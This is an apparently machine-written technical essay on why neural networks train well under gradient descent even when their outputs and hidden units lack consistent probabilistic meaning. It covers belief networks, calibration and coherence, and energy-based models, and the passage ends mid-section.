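# Gradient Descent as a General Function Approximator: Why Neural Networks Train Well Without Consistent Probabilistic Semantics

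## What are gradient descent, function approximation and probabilistic coherence?

An artificial neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune those numbers on examples until the formula turns inputs into useful outputs, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Teachers usually describe these formulas in terms of probability. McAllester (2020), in *The Fundamental Equations of Deep Learning*, defines a deep network as something that computes the probability of an output given an input. Trained networks nevertheless break the rules of probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put sets of related questions to seven current language models. Four of them gave probabilities that contradicted one another, and rewording the questions did not remove the contradictions. Networks work despite breaking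 these rules, and sometimes work better because of it. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports experiments in which language models that revised their beliefs by a learned rule of thumb often did better on later tasks than models that followed Bayes' rule, the method probability theory prescribes for revising beliefs.

One explanation for why neural networks train well is that gradient descent, the procedure that tunes them, can fit useful functions using any suitable formula, whatever the formula's parts mean. A rival explanation is that networks train well because engineers tune them against probabilistic scores. To choose between them, we need to specify what we mean by "the output is a probability", because the phrase can mean at least four different things.

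### Gradient descent by hand

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and most of them are multipliers called weights. The architecture is the set of operations the network applies and their order, which the designer fixes before tuning starts. In the simplest architecture, the operations are arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result, z, through a fixed nonlinear function called its activation. Two common activations are max(0, z), known as ReLU, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is called the forward pass.

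Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each parameter (the list of those slopes is the gradient), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process.

A case with one parameter shows all the arithmetic. Take the formula f(x) = wx and two examples: input 1 should give 2, and input 2 should give 3. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors,

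L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 3)².

Its slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 3) = 5w − 8. Starting at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the slope from w at each step.

| | w | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −8 | 6.5 |
| After one step | 0.8 | −4 | 1.7 |
| After two steps | 1.2 | −2 | 0.5 |

The best value is w = 1.6, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.1. The loss cannot reach zero because no line through the origin passes through both points. Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.6. With a step size of 0.5, the same procedure fails. The first step overshoots to w = 4, the loss rises to 14.5, and every later step lands farther from 1.6.

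With millions of parameters, the hard part is computing all the slopes efficiently. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule from the output backwards, so that each layer reuses the work of the layer above. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the method its name and made it standard. Suppose an input of 2 meets a weight of 0.5, passes through a ReLU, and then meets a weight of 3. The hidden value is 1 and the output is 3. If the target was 2, the output is too high by 1, and with half the squared error as the loss, that 1 is also the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The slope for the upper weight is this error times the hidden value, or 1 × 1 = 1. The slope for the lower weight is the error times the upper weight, the slope of the ReLU and the input, or 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. Increasing the lower weight from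 0.5 to 0.51 does raise the loss by about 0.06.

To train a network by gradient descent, Rumelhart and colleagues required only that each unit's input-output function have a bounded derivative. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, one of their networks, with two hidden units, learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The learned weights at mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the contributions from a symmetrical pattern cancel to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only symmetrical patterns cancel. One can follow all of this arithmetic without interpreting either hidden unit as representing a probability.

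Training algorithms for large networks usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2022) explain that this estimate is right on average and saves a lot of computation when the data set is large.

### What the universal approximation theorem leaves out

People often explain the success of neural networks by citing a theorem to the effect that networks can approximate anything. The theorem is true, and its exact form is worth having. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer,

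f(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x − θₖ),

where σ is the activation, the w's and β's are weights and the θ's are thresholds. Suppose σ is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval. Then for any continuous target function, any closed and bounded region of inputs and any tolerance ε, some choice of k, weights and thresholds keeps f within ε of the target over the whole region, if and only if σ is not a polynomial. The exception is easy to see. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, every sum of this kind is a polynomial of degree at most 3, however many units the designer adds.

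In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) proves without advanced mathematics that a network with a single input between 0 and 1 can approximate a target function g to within a tolerance ε. The proof applies when g changes by at most M per unit of input. Each hidden unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and the thresholds are ε/M apart. Each unit's output weight equals the change in g since the previous threshold, so the sum of the units is a staircase that equals g at every threshold. Between thresholds, g can change by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the error stays within the tolerance. With M = 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, fifty units are enough.

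Building the staircase has little to do with training. The weights are read off the target function, which has to be known everywhere in advance, whereas training supplies only examples. Gradient descent also could not move the thresholds, because a jump function has zero slope on both sides of the jump. Leshno and colleagues write that their 1993 paper "does not concern learning".

The same kind of construction also becomes too large as inputs are added. With d inputs, it needs a grid of cells whose number grows exponentially in d. At ten divisions per input, a 20-by-20-pixel image would need 10⁴⁰⁰ cells. Sutherland notes that exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, so any network of practical size that works must rely on some special property of the functions people care about.

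Jeremy Bernstein, lecturing at MIT in 2024, split the problem of machine learning into three questions: whether the architecture contains a network that fits the training data, whether training can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. Universal approximation addresses only the first. For the second, Sutherland cites a proof that finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit with squared loss, so no known method is fast on every instance. Training does far better in practice than this worst case suggests, but universal approximation does not explain why.

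Other methods share the property that the theorem proves for neural networks. Polynomials of unlimited degree, sums of sines and cosines, and decision trees can all approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Sutherland remarks that one hears "decision trees can do anything" less often, though it is just as true. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, worked out when the property holds for kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar a new input is to stored examples. One kernel method has a stronger guarantee than the 1993 theorem. Steinwart (2002), in *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent*, proved that with a suitable kernel and settings, a support vector machine's error rate approaches the lowest achievable one as the number of examples grows, whatever process generates the data. This result covers whether a good fit exists, whether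 the method finds it and how well it performs on new data, but not how many examples are enough. Since support vector machines have the stronger guarantee, theorems of this kind don't explain why neural networks in particular succeed.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A network that sorts images into categories ends its forward pass with one unrestricted number per category. These raw scores are the logits. John Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper for a 1989 conference, proposed a way to turn them into something with the form of a probability distribution and called it softmax. Raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the total:

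pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_N)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order survives, every value is positive, and the values sum to one.

Softmax is usually paired with the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the network's output for the correct category. If the second category was correct, the loss here is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. Bridle showed that the slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the output minus the target, which here gives 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. A gradient step therefore raises the second logit and lowers the other two. The update in the squared-error example above also depended on the output minus the target.

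People care about the number of mistakes, but gradient descent can't minimise that count directly because it stays flat as the parameters move and then jumps. Two neighbouring chapters of one set of University of Cambridge course notes justify replacing it with softmax cross-entropy in different ways. *Deep learning* plucks the formula "out of thin air" because it is differentiable, in the hope that it will work. *Probabilistic deep learning* derives the same formula by assuming that labels are random and that the network computes their distribution, then choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. Squared error comes from the same principle when the noise in the targets follows a bell curve of fixed width.

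The author prefers the probabilistic account for good reasons. It lets people derive loss functions instead of memorizing them, even when the right loss would be hard to guess, such as when noise varies with the input. But these reasons only show that probability helps people design losses. Every parameter update is the same under both accounts, so we can't tell from the updates alone which account explains the result.

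### Joint and conditional distributions

Probability theory constrains more than single lists of numbers. Take two uncertain facts about tomorrow, whether it rains and whether a train runs late. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination:

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Dry | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A conditional distribution describes one fact given the other. Among rainy days the chance of a late train is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, and among dry days it is 0.14/0.70 = 0.2. The law of total probability requires the overall chance of a late train to be the weighted average of the two, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

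### Four meanings of "the output is a probability"

*Normalization*, the weakest meaning, requires only that the numbers be positive and sum to one. A softmax layer guarantees this even with random weights, so a network can pass this test before it has learned anything. Networks without such a layer generally fail it. John Denker and LeCun observed in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* that training a digit recognizer on targets that sum to one does not make its outputs sum to one. They left the network unconstrained and converted its outputs afterwards, using statistics from a separate set of labelled images. A network can therefore learn to recognize digits even though its outputs are not probabilities in any sense.

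*Calibration* means that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given 70% happen. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that users need this because a decision has to weigh confidence against how much harm a mistake would do. In a well-known example in the Cambridge notes, a network labels a photograph "panda" at 57.7%. After the experimenters add a faint, carefully chosen pattern of noise, the label becomes "gibbon" at 99.3%. The outputs sum to one both times. A single error at 99.3% is compatible with calibration, since such answers should be wrong about once in 140 times. But people can produce these errors deliberately, and on images altered this way the stated percentages bear no relation to how often the label is right.

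A model's answers to different questions are *coherent* if a single joint distribution could have produced them all. Suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance of rain, a 0.6 chance of a late train if it rains, and a 0.2 chance of a late train if it stays dry. Asked directly for the overall chance of a late train, it gives 0.5. Each answer and its complement sum to one, but no table like the one above can contain all four answers, because the first three imply that the overall chance is 0.32.

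Potash found this pattern in real models. Their probabilities almost always summed to one, but several models violated the law of total probability when the condition was something they had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on estimates about populations. Averaging a model's figures for subgroups often gave a better answer than asking it for the overall figure, which suggests that the model had relevant knowledge that its direct answer didn't reflect.

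A forecaster can be well calibrated and still incoherent. For example, a forecaster might be asked about a drawn ball that is red, green or blue, and give a probability of 50% to each of six statements: "it is red", "it is not red", and the same pair for green and blue. Exactly three of the six statements are true on any draw, so the answers are perfectly calibrated when pooled. The probabilities of each statement and its denial sum to 100%, but those of the three colours sum to 150%. Conversely, a forecaster who gives red 90% and the other two colours 5% each is coherent, but badly calibrated if the colours are equally common.

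*Unit semantics* is the most demanding meaning, and the only one about the inside of the network. It requires every hidden unit to stand for a random variable, and all of these variables, the inputs and the outputs to belong to one joint distribution. Sigmoid belief networks, which are probability models built from on-off variables, are the most direct attempt to meet this requirement. In ordinary practice, designers attach meanings to the input and output units but not to the hidden ones, according to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The Carnegie Mellon University notes report that when researchers looked for the pictures that most activated a random mixture of hidden units in image classifiers, those pictures were as easy to interpret as the ones that most activated a single unit. This counts against treating single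 units as the natural carriers of meaning, although a random variable does not have to be easy to name.

Unit semantics would guarantee coherence if the forward pass computed the model's conditional probabilities exactly. But coherence does not require unit semantics. A program that looks up its answers in the rain-and-train table is perfectly coherent and has no hidden units.

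## Why does standard training conflict with reading a network as a probability model?

Each unit in a logistic network applies the logistic function, written σ, to a weighted sum of the values below it. The result lies between 0 and 1, so people often read it as the probability that the unit is "on". Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, turned this reading into an exact model, the sigmoid belief network. Ordinary training instead fits the data with a different function that has the same diagram and weights, and a step that improves the fit of one can worsen the fit of the other.

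### One diagram, two computations

In a sigmoid belief network, every unit is a random variable with the value 0 (off) or 1 (on). The units that feed into a unit are its parents. Once the parents have taken their values, the unit is on with probability σ(z), where z is the weighted sum of those values plus a constant, the bias. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over all the units gives a single joint distribution:

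P(s₁, …, s_N) = P(s₁ | parents of 1) × … × P(s_N | parents of N).

Any feedforward network of logistic units fits this description without any change to its connections, weights or biases. It lacks only a distribution over the inputs, which prediction doesn't require. The match is exact when there are no hidden units, because a single logistic unit connected directly to the inputs is a logistic regression model, and training it with cross-entropy is the same as fitting that model.

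With hidden units, an ordinary network no longer matches the belief network. In the belief network, a hidden unit is either on or off, and the output's probability is an average over those possibilities. The ordinary network instead gives the hidden unit a value such as 0.5 and passes that number upwards. According to Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, the exact difference is that the forward pass treats a hidden variable's expected value as if it were its actual value.

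Take a hidden unit H that is on with probability 0.5 for some input. It feeds an output unit through a weight of 6, and the output's bias is −1. The forward pass gives

σ(6 × 0.5 − 1) = σ(2) = 0.88.

In the belief network H is never half on. When it is on, the output is on with probability σ(5) = 0.99, and when it is off, with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. The overall probability is the average of the two cases:

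0.5 × σ(5) + 0.5 × σ(−1) = 0.63.

The two answers differ because the logistic function is curved, so averaging before applying it gives a different result from averaging afterwards. If the weight were 1 instead of 6, the curve would be nearly straight over the relevant range, and the answers would be 0.378 and 0.384. The answers are also close when H is almost certainly on or almost certainly off.

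The forward pass also ignores correlations between hidden units. If H is replaced with two units, each on half the time and with an output weight of 3, the forward pass still gives 0.88. The belief network gives 0.76 if the two units are independent, 0.63 if they always switch on together, and 0.88 only if exactly one is on at any time.

This matters for the popular picture of a network as a hierarchy of part detectors. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) describes a unit that should switch on only when an image contains both a car's wheel and its roof. Its weights make it about 95% likely to be on when both parts are present and about 5% likely when only one is. If each part is present with probability 0.5, independently, then both are present a quarter of the time, and averaging over all the cases gives the unit a 0.26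 probability of being on. The forward pass gives 0.05, the same as when one part is certainly present and the other certainly absent.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues also measured the error in image classifiers made of on-off units. They compared the class probabilities from the forward pass with those from sampling the units a thousand times. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions agree, was 6.0 for a small network that classified handwritten digits and 3.46 for a deeper one that classified photographs. When they passed each unit's variance forward along with its mean, the divergences fell to 0.06 and 0.21. In its simplest form, this correction divides the weighted sum by a factor that grows with the sum's variance, which moves the outputs of uncertain units closer to 0.5. In the example with H, the same correction lowers 0.88 to 0.74, a little over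 halfway to the exact answer.

### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Suppose the output in the example should be on in 75% of the training cases with this input. Ordinary training would lower the forward pass's value from 0.88 toward 0.75, while fitting the belief network would raise its probability from 0.63 toward 0.75. The table gives the slope of the average log-probability of the observed outputs with respect to each quantity. Training raises a quantity if its slope is positive and lowers it if the slope is negative.

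| | Ordinary network | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias | −0.131 | +0.052 |
| Weight from H to the output | −0.065 | +0.002 |
| Weighted sum coming into H | −0.196 | +0.092 |

Every sign is reversed. If ordinary training adjusts only the bias, the bias settles at about −1.9, where the forward pass gives exactly the true value, 0.75. With that bias, the belief network gives 0.56, which is further from 0.75 than the 0.63 it gave before training.

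Neal's formula for the belief network's gradient explains the difference. For one configuration of the units, the slope for the weight from unit j to unit i is

sⱼ × (sᵢ − σ(zᵢ)),

the parent's value times the gap between unit i's actual value and its probability of being on. The full slope averages this over all configurations of the hidden units, weighting each by its probability given both the input and the correct output. Knowing the output changes those weights. If the output in the example turns out to be on, the probability that H was on rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Backpropagation has no corresponding step. It fixes H's value at 0.5 from the input alone, and the correct output enters only through the error at the top.

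The network's output can still be a good probability. Ordinary training moved it from 0.88 to 0.75, the correct value. The conflict comes from reading the hidden units as random variables, so someone who thinks hidden units need no meaning can accept all the arithmetic above and see no problem.

### Training belief networks on their own terms

Training with the belief network's own gradient would remedy this, but that gradient requires an average over all configurations of the hidden units. A network with h hidden units has 2ʰ configurations, so 32 hidden units require about 4.3 billion terms for every training example. *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks* (Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1996) cites proofs that computing likelihoods in these networks is NP-hard in general, as is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy.

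The conflict does not come from a lack of expressive power. In *Deep belief networks are exact*, Smirnov (2026) proved that a sigmoid belief network with finite weights and at most n + 1 units per layer can exactly represent any distribution over n binary variables that gives every pattern a probability above zero. The construction starts with nearly all the probability on one pattern and transfers the right share to each other pattern in turn. Each transfer takes three layers, so ten variables take 3,070 layers. Finite weights make each transfer slightly noisy, but Smirnov uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some setting of the parameters makes the final distribution exactly right. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result shows that suitable parameters exist but gives no method for finding them.

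Neal avoided the sum by using Gibbs sampling. His method fixes the visible units at their values in a training case, then repeatedly goes through the hidden units, drawing a new value for each from its probability given all the other units. After enough rounds, the configurations that appear are a fair sample of those that could explain the training case, and averaging over them estimates the gradient. Every training case needs its own simulation, and it is hard to know how many rounds are enough.

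Neal tried the method on 250 examples with nine on-off attributes each, using six hidden units. After 800 passes, three trained networks predicted the ninth attribute from the other eight with error rates of 19% to 20% on the true distribution, where the best possible rate is 18.6%. The method also learned faster than the Boltzmann machine, an older model with symmetric connections that needs a further simulation to keep its probabilities normalized. Neal pointed out that a belief network can represent a diagnosis that a patient has disease A or disease B but probably not both. An ordinary network with separate output units can't represent this, because it gives only a probability for each disease on its own. Neal expected ordinary networks to remain the best choice for problems that don't need this ability, because their exact gradients generally allow faster learning.

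Saul and colleagues replaced sampling with an approximation from physics. It treats the hidden units as independent once the visible units are known, each with its own probability μᵢ of being on. Any choice of the μ's gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, and the bound is tighter when the approximation is closer to the true distribution of the hidden units given the visible ones. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the μ's to tighten the bound and adjusting the weights to raise it. Unlike the activations in a forward pass, each μ depends on the units above it as well as those below, so the observed data can affect every hidden unit. But the algorithm has to solve for the μ's by repeated updates for every training pattern. Raising the bound also doesn't always raise the likelihood, because the gap between them may have narrowed instead.

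Saul and colleagues tested the method on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a separate belief network for each digit, with 32 hidden units and 700 examples, and labelled each new image with the digit whose network gave it the highest score. The error rate on 4,000 test images was 4.6%. An earlier study had reported 5.6% for backpropagation on the same split of the data. The two systems are organized differently, but the results give no sign that treating the network as a probability model made the classifier worse. The disadvantages Saul and colleagues acknowledge are extra computation and more complicated learning rules.

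### An infinite model that the network does match

Li and colleagues kept ordinary training unchanged and looked for a probability model that it does fit correctly. They built one by changing the belief network in two ways.

The construction first removes shared parents. If a hidden unit feeds two units above it, each of those two units gets its own copy of it and of everything below it. The copies have the same weights but can take different values. Repeating this down to the inputs turns the network into a set of separate trees, one for each output.

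The next step is to replace every unit except the outputs with L copies, again duplicating everything below, and divide the weights by L. With three hidden layers and L = 100, one unit in the lowest hidden layer becomes a million copies for each path from it to an output. L then grows without limit.

In the example, L copies of H are each on with probability 0.5 and each connect to the output through a weight of 6/L, so the output receives 6 times the fraction of copies that are on. As L grows, that fraction approaches one half and the weighted sum approaches 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2. In the limit, the actual sum equals its expected value, so the forward pass can use the expected value in its place without error.

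Li and colleagues carry out the proof in a Markov network, a model in which a connection of weight w multiplies a configuration's score by eʷ when the units at both ends are on. Dividing each score by the total gives the probabilities. They argue in an appendix that, on a tree, this model has the same distribution as the belief network. The example is a counterexample when L is finite:

| Copies of H | Output probability, belief network | Output probability, Markov network |
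|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.631 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 0.877 | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Saul and colleagues had already observed that a sigmoid belief network generally corresponds to a Markov network with interactions among many units, not just pairs. The discrepancy disappears in the limit, so it doesn't affect the main theorems.

The first of these, Theorem 3.1, states that in the limit the probability of any unit being on, given the input, equals that unit's activation in the ordinary network. The proof adds up what each hidden parent contributes to the log-odds of the unit above it. A parent that is on with probability σ(p) and has weight θ contributes, through its L copies,

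L × ln[(1 + e^(p + θ/L)) / (1 + eᵖ)].

As L grows this tends to θσ(p), the weight times the parent's activation, which is exactly what the forward pass uses.

By Theorem 3.2, the infinite model's likelihood gradient also matches the gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss for every weight. In the proof, switching a unit on changes the probability of one copy of its parent from σ(S) to σ(S + w/L), where S is the weighted sum coming into the parent. For large L, the change is about (w/L)σ′(S). Backpropagation multiplies by the same factor, wσ′(S), at each layer, and the number of copies cancels the divisions by L.

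Ordinary training is therefore correct for some joint distribution, and Thomson and Page (2024) showed in *Neural Markov Prolog* that a short program in a logical language can specify the whole infinite model. But this distribution covers infinitely many copies of the hidden units, and it differs from the original belief network in two important ways. Each output has its own tree, so the outputs are independent once the input is known, and the model can't represent Neal's patient with one disease or the other. Observing an output also has a vanishingly small effect on any single hidden copy. In the belief network, learning that the output was on raised H's probability from 0.5 to 0.79, but in the infinite model each copy of H stays at 0.5. Li and colleagues hope to use their result to reason backwards from outputs to hidden units, but that requires a finite L, where the correspondence is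 only approximate.

The proof covers only logistic units. For ReLU, Li and colleagues rely on an earlier argument that a ReLU unit behaves like infinitely many logistic units with different biases. They suggest that other non-negative activations would work with suitable normalization, but leave the formal analysis for later.

The construction works for any weights, so a network with random weights has its own infinite model, just as a trained one does. This is a larger limitation if the aim is to explain why networks train well. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026), a more recent proposal, interprets each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) as a round of approximate probabilistic inference when the transformer uses logistic units. Its theorem also holds for both trained and random weights. Being able to interpret a network as a probability model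 therefore can't distinguish a good network from a useless one.

### Does fine-tuning with the probability model help?

Li and colleagues also tested whether their theory could improve real networks. They treated each hidden unit as the average of L on-off copies, so its value has mean p, the unit's activation, and variance p(1 − p)/L. They first trained a network in the ordinary way. Then, in each round of fine-tuning, they sampled hidden values that fit both the input and the correct output, and adjusted the weights to make the whole configuration more probable. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling over a landscape that is lower where the probability is higher, so successive samples can be far apart without being improbable. A large L keeps the method close to ordinary training, and a small L brings it closer to Gibbs sampling in the original belief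 network.

One set of experiments used artificial data with known probabilities. The networks had four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output, and trained for 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) before 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Each experiment was run 100 times. Fine-tuning with L = 10 brought the predictions significantly closer to the true probabilities in 9 of 14 conditions, and Gibbs sampling did so in 3.

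The pattern of gains from fine-tuning makes it doubtful that consistency with a probability model caused them. Most of the gains came on data from models with small weights, where long training had made the networks much worse. In one such case, the average error rose from 0.007 after 100 epochs to 0.034 after 1,000, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.024, so stopping at 100 epochs would have been far better. On data from the belief networks with the largest weights, fine-tuning with L = 10 made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning also introduced noise, added 20 epochs of training and averaged 1,000 sampled outputs for each prediction, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the probability model itself.

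The other experiments used Covertype, a public data set for predicting the type of forest cover. Li and colleagues made two yes-or-no tasks from it, with 1,000 examples each, and kept a fifth for testing. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of predictions with similar predicted probabilities.

| Task and initial training | Before fine-tuning | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, L = 10 | Gibbs sampling |
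|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, 100 epochs | 4.2% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Label 1, 1,000 epochs | 10.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Label 2, 100 epochs | 4.3% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Label 2, 1,000 epochs | 6.6% | 5.2% | 14.7% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduced the error in three of the four cases and nearly doubled it in the fourth. With only 200 test examples per task and no significance tests, even the improvements are weak evidence. Gibbs sampling, the method most faithful to the original belief network, clearly improved results in one case and clearly worsened them in two.

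Both methods were also slow. On one of the artificial data sets, 100 epochs of ordinary training took about 7 seconds. Fine-tuning a network with eight hidden units for 20 epochs took about 11 minutes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 46 minutes with Gibbs sampling.

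## What is the argument that training needs no probabilistic meaning?

If even a useless network has a matching probability model, perhaps training does not need a probabilistic meaning. The argument for this view has five premises.

1. A gradient step uses only the derivatives of a loss, so the step is the same whatever the parts of the network mean. LeCun, in *Energy-Based Models*, a set of slides from 2005, allows any module that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, both in its parameters and in the inputs it gets from other modules. The premise would be false if computing the step required knowing what a unit stood for.
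2. Networks of a practical size can express the function that the task needs. A counterexample would be a task on which every affordable network leaves a large error on the training examples, however one sets the weights.
3. Gradient descent finds weights with a low loss. Evidence against this would be a network for which someone can write down good weights by hand, but which training from random starting points keeps failing to find.
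4. The function that training finds also works on new inputs. Networks that fit their training examples but only guess on fresh ones would refute this, if it happened on tasks people care about.
5. Most tasks need only the right output ranked first, not correct probabilities. This fails wherever wrong probabilities lead to worse results even though the ranking is right.

The first four premises concern the inside of the network. If they hold, a network can be useful even if nobody has assigned a meaning to its hidden units. The fifth extends the argument to the outputs. If it also holds, the outputs can be badly calibrated or incoherent without doing much harm. Even if all five are true, they show only that training can succeed without a probabilistic meaning, not how much probabilistic losses contribute in the many systems that use them.

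### Scores in place of probabilities

Yann LeCun and Fu Jie Huang gave the clearest early version of the argument in their December 2004 slides, *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models*. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gave a longer version. An energy-based model assigns an input X and a candidate answer Y a single number E(X, Y), called the energy, which is lower when the two fit together better. To answer, the model searches for the Y with the lowest energy. The energies can be any numbers and don't have to sum to a particular total.

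Energies can often be converted into probabilities with a formula from physics, the Gibbs distribution:

P(Y given X) = e^(−βE(X, Y)) / (sum of e^(−βE(X, y)) over every possible answer y),

where β is any positive constant. The sum in the denominator is the partition function, and dividing by it is the normalization step. Softmax is the special case in which β is 1 and each energy is minus a logit. Doubling the logits in the earlier softmax example raises the first answer's probability from 0.665 to 0.867, but the same answer wins. Many different sets of probabilities therefore lead to the same decision, and LeCun and Huang ask why a system that only has to pick the best answer should estimate the whole distribution correctly.

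LeCun illustrates the point with a robot that meets an obstacle. It has to turn left or right, and a distribution over steering angles is of little use to it. The 2005 slides rank six kinds of question by difficulty, from "which label fits best?" to "how likely is this image among all images of airplanes?", and recommend training a machine to answer the easiest question that is sufficient for its task.

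LeCun and colleagues acknowledge that knowing which answer ranks first isn't always enough. If the output goes to a human decision-maker or a separately built system, its units matter, and they consider normalized probabilities the only consistent way to make separately trained energies comparable. A similar problem arises when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a car's camera system gives a 95% chance that the road is clear and a 5% chance that a pedestrian is on it. "Clear" ranks first, but the car should brake. Training the system to rank actions instead of facts, with "brake" as the right answer in such cases, works, but it fixes how bad each mistake is at training time, whereas a correct probability can be reused when that changes.

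### What normalization costs

LeCun and Huang credit probabilistic models with a well-justified loss, parts that can be combined, and some useful algorithms. But they object to having to compute the partition function, which sums over every possible answer. This is trivial for ten digits but infeasible for restoring a photograph, where each possible image is an answer. There are about 10⁹⁶³ possible 400-pixel images with 256 shades of grey.

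Language models avoid an intractable sum by normalizing over the vocabulary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as Miranda (2026) explains in *Why Energy-Based Models?*. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means a million terms in total, whereas a model that gave one energy to the whole sequence would need about 10⁹⁴. In 2006 even the smaller sum was hard to compute. LeCun and colleagues mention a neural language model whose developers had to approximate the sum over the dictionary and train on a cluster of machines. Current language models compute such sums routinely, so the objection that normalization takes too much computation is now much weaker for text than for images or video.

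The other complaint is that normalization restricts the choice of architecture. The slides even include neural networks among the building blocks that probabilistic models don't normally allow. This is too strong in general, since a designer can put a softmax on top of any network that processes the input. The restriction matters when the candidate answer also goes into the network and can take infinitely many values.

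LeCun and Huang show this with the task of squaring a number, where the right answer to X is Y = X². One suitable energy is (Y − X²)², which is lowest at the right answer. The Gibbs formula turns it into a bell curve centred there. They compare it with a saturated energy, which has the same lowest point but levels off as Y moves away, as 1 − e^(−(Y − X²)²) does. Both energies give the right answer for every X. But the saturated one never rises above 1, so with β = 1 the term e^(−E) never falls below about 0.37. Its integral over the whole number line is therefore infinite, and the formula gives no probability distribution.

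Limiting Y to a finite range would make the total finite, but the probabilities would then depend on the range. With the formula above and a range centred on the right answer, the probability that Y lies within 1 of that answer is 34% if the range is 10 wide and 0.4% if it is 1,000 wide, even though the model's answer is the same in both cases.

The example supports the fifth premise, but it also shows that two energies with the same lowest point can train a network very differently. If the network's prediction is off by 3 and the energy serves as the loss, the slope with respect to the prediction is 6 for the squared energy and 0.0007 for the saturated one. Gradient descent would hardly move with the saturated energy. The first premise guarantees that a step exists, but the step may be too small to be useful.

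### Training parts that do not fit together

Engineers were already breaking normalization to get better results. Speech recognizers multiplied the probability of a sequence of sounds by the probability of the recorded signal given those sounds, and they worked better when engineers raised the first factor to some power. Raising 0.9 and 0.1 to the power 0.5 gives 0.95 and 0.32, which sum to 1.27, so the result is no longer a distribution. Taking minus the logarithm of the modified product gives a weighted sum of two energies, and the weight is one more number to tune. LeCun and Huang see no need for such a model to follow the rules of probability.

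Without normalization, separately trained parts are harder to combine. If one model gives two answers energies of 0 and 1 and another gives them 300 and 100, the second model determines the result when the energies are added, because its energies are on a larger scale. The remedy in the slides is end-to-end training, in which gradient descent adjusts all the parts together, including their scales.

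LeCun and colleagues describe a handwriting reader built this way. A program cuts the ink at many candidate places, and a network scores each piece as each possible character. Every path through the pieces is a possible reading, and its energy is the sum of the scores along the path. Backpropagation carries the error on the whole word back through the paths to the network. Nobody has to mark where one letter ends and the next begins, or give the individual scores a meaning of their own. But the developers trained the commercial version, which read bank cheques, with the negative log-likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy. LeCun and colleagues even defend the system against a published claim that it lacked a well-defined probability distribution over readings. Their most successful example therefore supports end-to-end training more than it supports doing without probability.

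### How training can reach zero loss and learn nothing

The obvious loss for giving right answers low energies is the average energy of the right answer over the training examples. LeCun and colleagues tested this loss on the squaring task with 200 examples, drawing X at random between −1 and 1.

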